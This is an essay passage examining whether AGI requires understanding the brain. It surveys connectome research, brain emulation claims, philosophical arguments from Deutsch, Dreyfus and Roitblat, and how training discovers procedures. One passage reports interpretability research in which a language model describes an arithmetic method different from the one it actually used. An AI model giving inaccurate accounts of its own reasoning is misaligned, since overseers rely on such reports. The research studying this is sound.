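Hassenstein and Reichardt had the gist of the procedure more than half a century before anyone knew which cells carried it out. In 2013, researchers showed that two families of neurons, T4 and T5, are the first in the fly's visual pathway to respond to one direction of motion and not the others. These cells do something more complicated than multiplying two signals.

### The worm: a complete map since 1986

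Some of the largest projects in neuroscience aim to produce a connectome, a map of the neurons of a nervous system and the connections between them. Neurons communicate mostly at synapses, where one cell releases a chemical that excites or inhibits the next. To map the synapses, researchers preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

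John White and colleagues published the first connectome in 1986, for *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. The work took 15 years, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The team's computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, was inadequate, so they traced the neurons through printed images with coloured pens. They recorded about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections, and pieced the map together from several worms. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, which revised the map in 2011, cautioned that wiring diagrams were probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but might not be sufficient.

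The caution was justified, because forty years after White's map, no simulated worm does everything a real one does, such as learning to avoid a smell that it associates with harm. OpenWorm, a project that volunteers and scientists began in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail and zigzags towards an attractive chemical.

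Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring predicts the way signals travel between its neurons. They bred worms whose neurons fire in response to purple light and glow when active. They then stimulated one neuron at a time in 113 worms and watched the others, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the worm's head. They also ran the same experiment in a simulation based on the connectome to find out what the wiring alone would predict.

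Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly tended to respond more strongly, but the overall fit was poor. The score was below 0 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. The researchers then chose the connection strengths that best fitted their data, without adding any connections missing from the map. The fit improved but was still poor.

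This is partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue and affect cells they aren't wired to. In mutant worms that can't release many of these chemicals, signals followed the wiring diagram somewhat more closely, though still not well. Biologists had long thought these chemical signals were slow, but Randi and colleagues found some that took effect in less than a second.

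In the experiment, the worms could not move and were less active than normal ones, and the simulation relied on textbook assumptions about timing, so some of the mismatch may come from the simulation itself. However, nobody has a better simulation to compare it with, even though biologists know this nervous system better than any other.

### What a connectome lacks

A connectome shows that two neurons have a synapse, and often how large it is. It doesn't reliably show how strongly one neuron affects the other, or even whether the first excites or inhibits the second. In the worm, for example, a neuron that senses temperature has the machinery to inhibit its partner through one chemical, but excites it because it also releases another chemical.

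It also leaves out modulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine and neuropeptides change how whole circuits respond. A hungry fly and a well-fed one can have the same wiring but react differently to the same drop of sugar. Modulation is hard to add to a model because even the worm has over 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have so far identified 461 pairs of a neuropeptide and a receptor it activates.

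Finally, a connectome is a snapshot of one dead animal, whereas learning changes the strength of synapses and sometimes creates or removes them. The snapshot may contain traces of what the animal learned, but not the rules by which it learned. It is also unclear how much of the detail is shared across the species rather than specific to the individual. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and nobody knows how much that affects their behaviour.

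Researchers could fit a model to recordings of neural activity instead of working from the biology. One group did this with data from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The group estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### The fly: a map that makes testable predictions

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) presents the connectome of an adult fruit fly, an animal that can fly, navigate and form long-term memories. The connectome contains 139,255 neurons. Some papers give about 127,000 because they used an earlier version that lacked many of the light-sensing cells, as *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* explains.

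The same year, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned that earlier version into a simulation. Every simulated neuron follows the same rule. Its voltage rises or falls when neurons connected to it fire, and leaks back towards a resting value in between. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires. The researchers took the number of synapses from the map and used a separate program's predictions of which neurons excite and which inhibit. They had to choose only one number themselves, the effect of a single synapse.

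They then activated the simulated taste neurons that detect sugar. The activity spread through the network to a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, as happens in a real fly. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, the motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the map.

In a broader test, the researchers used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, and then used light to activate each type in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would, and it was right about 10 of them but missed 4 others. Its overall accuracy was 95%. Always predicting "no effect" would have scored 87%, but 11 types picked at random would have been very unlikely to include 10 correct ones. Of all 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91% were consistent with experiments,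 or 84% if this test is excluded. Biologists had linked one group of taste neurons to an attraction to salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding, and an experiment confirmed it.

Several of the failures had causes one would expect from the worm. The model leaves out neuropeptides, and it was wrong about a neuron that apparently works through them. It also did badly with some inhibitory neurons, because every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect.

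Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about short, well-studied pathways from a sense organ to a muscle, whereas the worm experiment measured the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons throughout the head. The two studies therefore don't show that a fly's wiring is more informative than a worm's. Wiring seems to be a good guide to which neurons take part in a reflex but a poor guide to exactly what they do.

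A wiring map is a much better guide to neural activity when researchers also know what the circuit is for. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a model of the fly's motion pathway with 45,669 neurons of 64 types, connected as in the real fly. The map left 734 numbers undetermined, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. They set these by training the model to detect motion in video clips, without showing it any recordings of neural activity. The model's neurons still behaved much as 26 earlier studies had reported for real ones, and its T4 and T5 neurons detected the direction of motion. The model predicted direction badly when the 734 numbers were set at random.

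In Marr's terms, the researchers combined knowledge of the problem with partial knowledge of the mechanism and recovered much of the rest. This method is hard to extend to thought because it needs an exact statement of the problem. "Work out which way the image is moving" is exact enough to train a network on, but nobody can state as precisely what problem the human prefrontal cortex solves.

Until recently, the fly maps also left out most of the connections between the brain and the body. A map of the fly's entire nervous system appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that local circuits throughout the body control much of the fly's behaviour, which challenges the idea of central control.

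### The mouse and the human

The largest wiring map of a mouse brain covers about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, roughly 0.2% of the brain. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025), the MICrONS consortium recorded around 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then mapped the same tissue. The map contains more than 200,000 cells, not all of them neurons, and half a billion synapses. Because the recordings and the wiring come from the same animal, researchers can study how neurons' activity relates to their connections. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* found that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect to each other, even across visual areas.

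*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial neural network trained on recordings from mouse visual cortex. It can predict how the neurons will respond to kinds of images that were not in its training data. These predictions are useful, but they don't explain what procedure the cortex uses, and the workings of the artificial network also need explaining. The map is also incomplete. People have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons, and many important connections lead out of the cube to unmapped parts of the brain.

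The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as a fly's. The 86 billion figure is an average from a 2009 study in which Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved four brains into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei in samples of it. The four counts differed by several billion. The largest human brain sample imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

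Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the cost per neuron at $16,500 for the original worm connectome and about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 a neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would take up at least 2 zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. These obstacles are financial, and costs may keep falling. Recording is harder because the brain has to survive the measurement, whereas dead tissue can be imaged over years. Nobody has recorded every impulse of every neuron in any animal.

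### A microprocessor as a test animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried to find out whether the methods of neuroscience would be enough if researchers had all the data. They chose the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer, which engineers understand at every level. Enthusiasts had already photographed a nearly identical chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made a perfect simulation possible. Jonas and Kording treated this simulation as an animal whose three behaviours were starting up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

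They began with lesions, removing parts to find out what stopped working. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all the games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These 385 belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, the small circuits that add two binary digits, and aren't specific to any game. But a neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might conclude that one of them was specialised for Donkey Kong.

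Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched on more often when the last point drawn on the screen had a certain brightness. Neuroscientists would call this tuning, but the transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness. The average activity of different regions showed brain-like rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influences between regions found some real ones and missed others.

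One method, an analysis of the wiring, identified the transistors that store information. Another reduced the activity of the whole chip to six patterns and found its clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. But no method revealed that a processor repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result, which students learn in their first course on computers.

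Some critics thought the comparison was unfair. Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher, told *The Economist* in 2017 that the 6502 was about as different from a brain as it could be, because it does one thing at a time whereas a brain does many at once. He added that neuroscience had made real progress, for instance on how the visual system handles lines and shapes. Jonas and Kording concede many of the differences. They also admit that they studied the chip only while it was starting games, and suggest that someone who already understood binary numbers and could control the inputs to one region might have found the adder.

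This last point seems to me the most important one.

The methods failed when the researchers applied them without a hypothesis about what the chip was doing, while Hassenstein and Reichardt succeeded with a good hypothesis and very little data. If researchers lack ideas as well as data, the second half of premise 4 looks stronger, because they can forecast the cost of mapping a neuron but not when someone will have the ideas they need.

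### Copying a brain without understanding it

Whole brain emulation would get round part of this difficulty. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. Its builders would not need to know the brain's procedures, just as someone can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. Researchers would record the living brain's activity, then preserve the brain, map its structure, and build a model that fits both the recordings and the map. They would connect the model to a real or simulated body and compare its behaviour with the original's.

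Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which produces the right outputs but not necessarily in the same way as the original. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

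The photocopier comparison is imperfect because people building a brain emulation have to know which parts of the brain to copy. Experts disagree about whether neurons and synapses are enough, or whether an emulation must also include neuropeptides, hormones, the glial cells that surround neurons, or even individual molecules. Settling this requires some knowledge of how the brain works, so emulation reduces the understanding that builders need but doesn't eliminate it.

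The best-known attempt to simulate a human brain did not get far. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said in a talk that it could be done within ten years, and in 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project around his plan, with a proposed budget of about €1 billion over a decade. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists criticised the project's narrow aims and its management in an open letter and threatened to boycott it. A mediator's report in 2015 upheld much of the criticism, and the project changed its leadership and gave up simulating a whole human brain as its central goal. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and produced a detailed brain atlas, shared computing facilities for researchers, and models of individual patients' brains to help plan epilepsy surgery.

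This record is a good reason to distrust confident dates for brain simulation. It is weaker evidence about whether emulation is possible, because the project never had the data that an emulation requires. Computing power was not the main obstacle. Researchers have since used large computer clusters to run networks of much simplified neurons that approach the size of a human brain, but nobody knows how the neurons would have to be connected to copy anyone's brain.

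Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic about small animals. They estimate that recording technology has improved about a hundredfold since 2008, and propose studying worms, fish larvae and flies to find out which biological details matter before anyone tries to emulate a mammal. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so progress may be slow partly because so few have tried. But although they want the field to succeed, they expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They report that no model of any animal scores well on all the qualities an emulation should have.

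### The fly that a company said it had uploaded

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's original claim, and Eon's chief executive described the fly as a "real uploaded animal".

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain is the model by Shiu and colleagues (Shiu now works at Eon), and the body is an existing simulation. A few neurons in the brain model set the fly's speed and direction, but separate software that engineers had trained to imitate walking flies moves the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. The fly's visual system is connected, but Eon Systems calls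 its activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely influences behaviour. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

Outsiders were sceptical, even those sympathetic to the goal. Preserving Hope published *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, and Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed definitions and tests of success.

The most useful response was an experiment by Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026). In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's legs to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. The artificial network had done all the learning, and the researchers argue that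 a randomly connected network could have worked just as well as the worm's brain.

Lifelike movement is therefore no evidence that a model reproduces a brain. Eon's fly is less arbitrary than the sphinx, since its designers linked neurons to behaviours, such as turning and feeding, that experiments had connected with those neurons. But its realistic gait comes from the trained software, and the best evidence for its brain model still comes from the predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested in living flies two years earlier.

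No comparable model of a mouse exists. TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* reports that Eon wants to build a full emulation of a mouse's brain within two years, and calls the timeline ambitious. Current mapping projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse's brain, so it is hard to see where a wiring map of the rest would come from.

### What neuroscientists do understand

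Biologists understand some of the brain's workings well. They understand the nerve impulse about as well as engineers understand a transistor. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described how charged particles flowing through the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre produce an impulse, and their equations gave a speed for the impulse close to the one they measured. Biologists also know in great detail how synapses work and what many drugs do to them. In sea slugs, Eric Kandel and his colleagues traced simple forms of learning to changes in the strength of particular synapses.

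At the level of circuits, researchers can explain how a fly detects motion and much of how it decides to eat. A ring of neurons in the fly's brain works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. In mammals, researchers know how early visual areas pick out edges, and that some neurons in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular place.

Some of this knowledge is good enough for people to replace part of the system with an artificial part, a demanding test that Jonas and Kording mention. A cochlear implant bypasses the damaged sensory cells of the inner ear and stimulates the auditory nerve, and many users can follow speech. Nobody could build such a replacement for the parts of the brain that work out what the speaker meant.

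Neuroscientists best understand single cells, the early stages of the senses, the control of simple movements and small circuits with an obvious purpose. They know much less about how billions of neurons together plan a journey, follow an argument or solve an unfamiliar problem, and why any of this is conscious is a separate question. They can often name the brain areas involved in those abilities, but they can't write down the procedures. The first half of premise 4 is therefore true of thought but false of much else that brains do, and it supports the missing-knowledge argument only if someone building AGI would need the procedures that remain unknown.

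## Must the mind be understood before one can be built?

Premise 3 is that nobody can build an AGI without knowing more about how minds work. People who hold similar views disagree about what knowledge is missing. David Deutsch wants a philosophical theory, Hubert Dreyfus and his followers point to bodily skill, and Herbert Roitblat asks for a scientific theory of general intelligence, but none of them is mainly asking for more neuroscience.

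### A theory of how people create explanations

Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford and a pioneer of quantum computing, is certain that AGI is possible. In "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon* (abridged in Oxford Martin School, 2012), he argues that the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory to emulate any physical object in as much detail as one likes, and that a brain is a physical object. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a sympathetic blog post, argues more simply that if a brain can have general intelligence, it seems natural that a machine could too.

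Yet Deutsch wrote that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been. He thinks this is because programmers don't know what the program is supposed to do. In his view, people are distinctive because they create new explanations, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Deutsch takes this idea from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of how science grows and extends it to all human learning, including how a child learns a language. He calls the development of AGI "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology", so a perfect connectome would not supply what he thinks is missing. In a line from the full essay, highlighted in the blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014), he compares trying to create an AGI without understanding in detail how it works to hoping that a skyscraper will fly if it is tall enough.

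His best argument concerns specifications. Someone writing a program to convert temperatures can specify the correct output for each input. But nobody can list in advance the acceptable outputs of a program meant to produce a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. Whoever wrote the list would already have created the explanations.

Readers argued about this passage in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One replied that a program could generate hypotheses at random and check them against the data, so the only difficulty was efficiency: "Creativity is just search." Another answered that this was correct but no more helpful than saying that dark matter is just physics. The first reader is right that recognising a good answer can be much easier than listing all the good ones. Software can check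 a mathematical proof that nobody had thought of when the software was written. But a hypothesis can agree with the data without explaining it. The orbit model that Vafa and colleagues studied predicted its data very accurately with no sensible law of force behind it, so it would have passed a test of its predictions alone.

Deutsch (2019) writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that an AGI has no fixed, testable criterion of success, so programmers will have to give up setting an objective and training a program to meet it. Designers improve a chess engine by confining its attention to promising moves, but an AGI might decide in mid-game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or to invent a different game. Deutsch expects people to recognize an AGI when they see one, but adds that this won't help them create it.

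More recently, Deutsch accepted something closer to a test. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Sam Altman proposed that a future GPT-8 might solve quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum physics, and explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates the exchange to 24 September 2025. A machine could be general without passing the test, since nearly every physicist alive would fail it. More importantly, the test doesn't depend on how the machine was made. If OpenAI trained GPT-8 by setting objectives and it passed, Deutsch would have to conclude that its builders had not needed his theory.

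Deutsch also thinks that only one idea may be missing. He argues that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for this ability must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A reader on LessWrong objected that intelligence might require four components, of which chimpanzees have three. The fourth could then be small, but it would be no use by itself to engineers who lacked the other three.

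### Skill that nobody can write down

Dreyfus's argument rests on what the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Polanyi's example was riding a bicycle. Riders who start to fall to the left turn the handlebar to the left, which sends them round a slight curve and brings them upright. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature they need is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Riders follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it wouldn't make them better at cycling. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought most expertise was like this. When experts try to state the rules they follow, they describe how a less skilled person would do the job, and a program built from those rules performs at that lower level.

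Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, extends the argument to neural networks. He concedes that AlphaGo learned something tacit. Expert Go players often say only that a position has "good shape", and AlphaGo learned to judge positions without anyone stating what good shape is. But he argues that Go belongs to an idealised world of exact rules, whereas people acquire their tacit knowledge by having bodies, growing up in a culture and acting on things. Acting matters especially for learning about causes, because we find out whether A causes B by changing A and seeing what happens. Computers, in his words, "are not in the world". He concludes that AGI is impossible in principle, a much stronger claim than premise 3.

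Fjelland offers two ways to check whether a machine has what he thinks is missing. One is the "mini-Turing test" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie, in which a machine must answer questions about causes as easily as a three-year-old can. The other is a conversation he had with Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot. He asked whose hand he would be holding if he shook Mitsuku's. The program answered correctly and called the question dumb, but could not explain why, which he says any child could do.

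Mitsuku relied largely on replies that people had written for it. Large language models now explain such things routinely, so by the standard of that conversation, machines have gained much of the missing knowledge. Fjelland could reply that the models learned it from text written by people with bodies. That is probably true, but it means a machine can acquire the knowledge without having a body or a childhood. His further requirement, that a machine must grow up and belong to a culture, does not test ability, because a system could fail it and still do everything a person can do at a desk.

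A program can also intervene in its surroundings. In ARC-AGI-3, a model learns what a control does by using it. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had a program learn to ride a simulated bicycle by trying out movements, with a penalty for falling over and without being given Polanyi's rule. Riding a simulated bicycle is far simpler than navigating a crowded pavement, but it is the kind of skill that was supposed to be out of reach because nobody could put it into words.

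A newer version of the argument comes from the computer scientist Peter Denning, whose 2026 book *Turing's Mistake* is the subject of Taylor & Francis' *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*. Denning cites Cyc, a project that has collected common-sense facts by hand since the 1980s. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, but these did not give expert systems enough common sense to perform at the level of human experts. He concludes that nobody can encode tacit knowledge for a machine, and admits that how people hold it is "largely a mystery".

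Cyc is good evidence that people can't write common sense down, but it isn't evidence about machines that learn from examples. Denning himself expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge that people can't read. If he is right, a machine can acquire know-how that nobody encoded. His argument then supports a different worry, that this know-how may not match the human kind and so may fail in ways people don't expect.

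### A theory of general intelligence

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that people do most of the work credited to AI. He calls this "anthropogenic debt". He lists 17 things that people contribute to a language model, including the training data, the number and type of layers, the training task and the wording of the user's request. The only contribution he lists for the machine is adjusting its parameters (the strengths of its connections).

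According to Roitblat, the hard part of many problems is finding a useful way to look at them. For example, cutting two opposite corners off a chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover them exactly? They can't, because each domino covers one square of each colour, and the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. This insight also settles the question for larger boards, whereas someone working by trial and error could spend a very long time on this board and would have to start again on the next. Roitblat thinks that no step-by-step procedure produces insights like this one, and that current models can only report insights that people have already published.

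He says that a theory of general intelligence must describe the hidden structures and processes between a system's inputs and its behaviour. It must also explain how a system can form its own representation of a problem and handle many types of problem, including those with no clear goal. High benchmark scores could not show that anyone had found such a theory, because a correct answer doesn't reveal the method that produced it. He asks instead for experiments designed to distinguish general methods from specialised ones, modelled on 1980s research into whether animals that pass a test have learned a concept or only a set of associations.

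Roitblat is right that a score doesn't show what method produced it, but he goes too far when he calls the inference from success to intelligence a fallacy. Scientists regularly infer causes from effects by finding cases where rival explanations predict different results. A model that could only repeat published arguments should do badly on unpublished problems. The recent results on FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly unpublished, are therefore evidence that models can do more than repeat published arguments, though only on problems with definite answers.

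The marathon comparison also gives the machine too little credit. People inherit the layout of their brains from evolution and do exercises chosen by teachers, but they still get credit for what they learn. A machine's reliance on human contributions matters where it can't take over that work. That limits what the machine can do, but Roitblat needs a further argument to show that its builders must have a theory of general intelligence. The 17 human contributions didn't come from such a theory, and developers found many of them by trial and error.

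Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Voss and Jovanović (2023) similarly argued in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* that no project had combined the right theory with enough money. They had an interest in saying so, because Peter Voss's company was developing an alternative to language models. Most of their requirements are abilities, such as forming concepts and planning, and engineers can try to produce an ability without a theory of it. One requirement that still points to a real gap is that a system keep learning throughout its life, since a language model normally stops changing its connections when training ends. Astra could build on what it had learned about a game only because its harness preserved its notes or its earlier reasoning.

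### Evolution had no theory

The most direct objection to premise 3 is that general intelligence has already arisen without anyone understanding it. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without intelligence or foresight to guide it, so people, who do have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it too, and much faster. A contributor to *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* made the same point, replying "we have one case of it working" to another reader who doubted that selection among programs could produce one that passes for human.

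In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out a flaw in this inference. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did. Even if it evolved on only one planet in a trillion trillion, the people there would still find that it had evolved on theirs. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth therefore doesn't show that evolution would be likely to produce it again, or that engineers who imitated evolution would be likely to succeed.

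Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that this selection effect doesn't distort. Crows and octopuses solve problems well, and their ancestors separated from ours long before any of them had large brains. Observers had to descend from a lineage that became intelligent, but our existence didn't require crows to be clever. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that one can answer the objection wholly or in part, depending on disputed rules for reasoning from one's own existence. However, this evidence covers only part of the way to human intelligence, since crows can't do things like mathematics.

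The selection effect is less of a problem for the argument against premise 3. Even if evolution was extraordinarily lucky, it produced minds without understanding them, so understanding is not strictly necessary. A defender of the premise has to argue that understanding is necessary in practice, because without it the search would take far too long or require too much computing power.

Deutsch also argues that breeding an AGI by selection requires a judge that can already think, to tell which programs are closer to thinking. But evolution had no such judge, only differences in survival and reproduction. In his own account of prehistory, Deutsch argues that evolution can't have selected for the ability to innovate, because hardly anyone innovated for hundreds of thousands of years. Early humans benefited from copying complicated behaviour, such as making fire, and to copy it they had to guess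 what each step was for. If he is right, selection for preserving culture produced creative minds without any test for creativity. Deutsch also objects that repeating the process in a computer would be monstrously immoral because of the suffering it would cause, which is a reason not to try it rather than evidence that it would fail.

### Engines and aeroplanes

Engineers have often built things before anyone had a theory of how they worked. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712. More than a century later, in 1824, Sadi Carnot asked how much work an ideal engine could get from heat, and physicists stated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. By then James Watt and others had made steam engines far more efficient.

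But Newcomen's engine depended on something natural philosophers had discovered in the previous century, that air has weight and will push a piston into a vacuum. The engine filled a cylinder with steam, cooled the steam so that it condensed, and let the atmosphere push the piston down. Newcomen needed to know that this would happen, but he didn't need the theory of heat.

Aeroplanes are a closer comparison because birds could already fly. The Wright brothers calculated lift with the formula

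L = k × S × V² × C

where S is the area of the wing, V is the speed of the air, C depends on the shape and angle of the wing, and k is a constant. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, tested small model wings of many shapes and recorded the results in tables. They also worked out that the accepted value of k, 0.005, was much too high, and that it should be about 0.0033. They flew in December 1903.

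The Wrights needed accurate measurements of lift and drag and a way to control an aeroplane in the air. Watching birds suggested to them that they could balance it by twisting its wings. They did not need to know how feathers grow or how a bird's brain coordinates its muscles, and they had no theory of why wings produce lift. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Zhukovsky were developing the mathematics in the same decade, and Ludwig Prandtl published a practical theory of whole wings in 1918.

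Someone who accepts premise 3 can reply that the Wrights could measure lift and knew how far short they were. Nobody has an agreed unit of general intelligence. The closest thing AI developers have is a scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. They found that a language model's error in predicting text falls in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the model's size cuts the error by about 5%. Like the Wrights' tables, this law let engineers plan the next machine without knowing why it holds. But it predicts only how well a model will guess text, not which jobs the model will be able to do.

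### How training finds a procedure nobody wrote

COMEST's 2019 study contrasts model-driven technology, which engineers build from a theory of how something works, with data-driven technology, for which they collect examples and let an algorithm find the regularities. COMEST's judgement that brain models are immature is a serious objection to building AGI by the model-driven method. Today's AI is built by the data-driven method, which can produce a procedure its designers never specified.

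Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours. On such a clock, 100 + 20 is 7, because the count starts again at 113. The training went as follows:

1. The connections began with random strengths. Given two numbers, the network assigned a probability to each of the 113 possible answers, and at first these were guesses.
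2. A formula converted the probability p that it had given to the right answer into an error, −log p. This is zero when p is 1 and grows as p gets smaller.
3. An algorithm called backpropagation worked back through the network and calculated, for each connection w, how much the error E would change if that connection became slightly stronger. Mathematicians write this quantity as ∂E/∂w.
4. The software replaced each w with w − η × ∂E/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step, so that every connection changed a little in the direction that reduced the error.
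5. The software repeated the last three steps thousands of times.

The researchers used 30% of all possible pairs of numbers for training. The network first memorised those pairs and failed on the others. Much later in the same training, which also penalised strong connections, it began to get the others right too. Nanda and colleagues took it apart to find out how. It was converting each number into angles, like positions on a clock face, and combining them with a rule from trigonometry:

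cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network then chose the answer whose angles fitted best, although nobody had given it any trigonometry. The same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that networks with a slightly different design can learn another procedure for the same task.

Developers train large language models in the same way, with text in place of sums. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that it had trained further by rewarding correct final answers, with no worked examples to imitate. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training it also started to write longer reasoning, recheck its steps and try a different approach when one failed. This is a counterexample, at least for problems with checkable answers, to Roitblat's claim that a model can't switch strategies unless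 its designers have built in both. It is less clear how much R1-Zero discovered, because Yang Yue and colleagues found later that year that models without this further training often solve just as many problems if they get enough attempts. The rewards may mostly have made the model more reliable at using what it had already learned from human writing.

A good defence of premise 3 against all of this is that step 2 needs a right answer. That is easy to supply for addition and nearly as easy for a mathematics competition, but nobody has a formula for the error in a political judgement or a choice of research topic. Deutsch's argument about specifications survives as an argument about what to reward, no longer about how to write the program.

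Because training produces the procedure, developers often don't know what it is. Nanda and colleagues could work out their network's procedure because it had a single layer and did one task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced some of what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the total, while another computed the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, so in Polanyi's terms it could do more than it could tell. The researchers wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

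This ignorance causes problems. Fjelland describes a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the wolf pictures. The University of Washington team behind it chose the pictures to produce this flaw and test whether people would notice, but networks also pick up similar shortcuts by accident. Still, developers routinely build competent systems that they don't understand, so premise 3 can't rest on a general rule that understanding must come first.

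### The Bitter Lesson

In the 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued that building human knowledge into AI usually helps at first but later holds it back. Chess programs that relied on massive search beat those that relied on human understanding of the game, and the same happened later in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In each case the winning method was general and improved as computers became faster. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in methods of search and learning rather than their ideas about the contents of minds.

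If he is right, premise 3 is a bad guide for research as well as false. Researchers who waited for a theory of the mind and then programmed it into a machine would lose to others who had spent that time on general learning methods.

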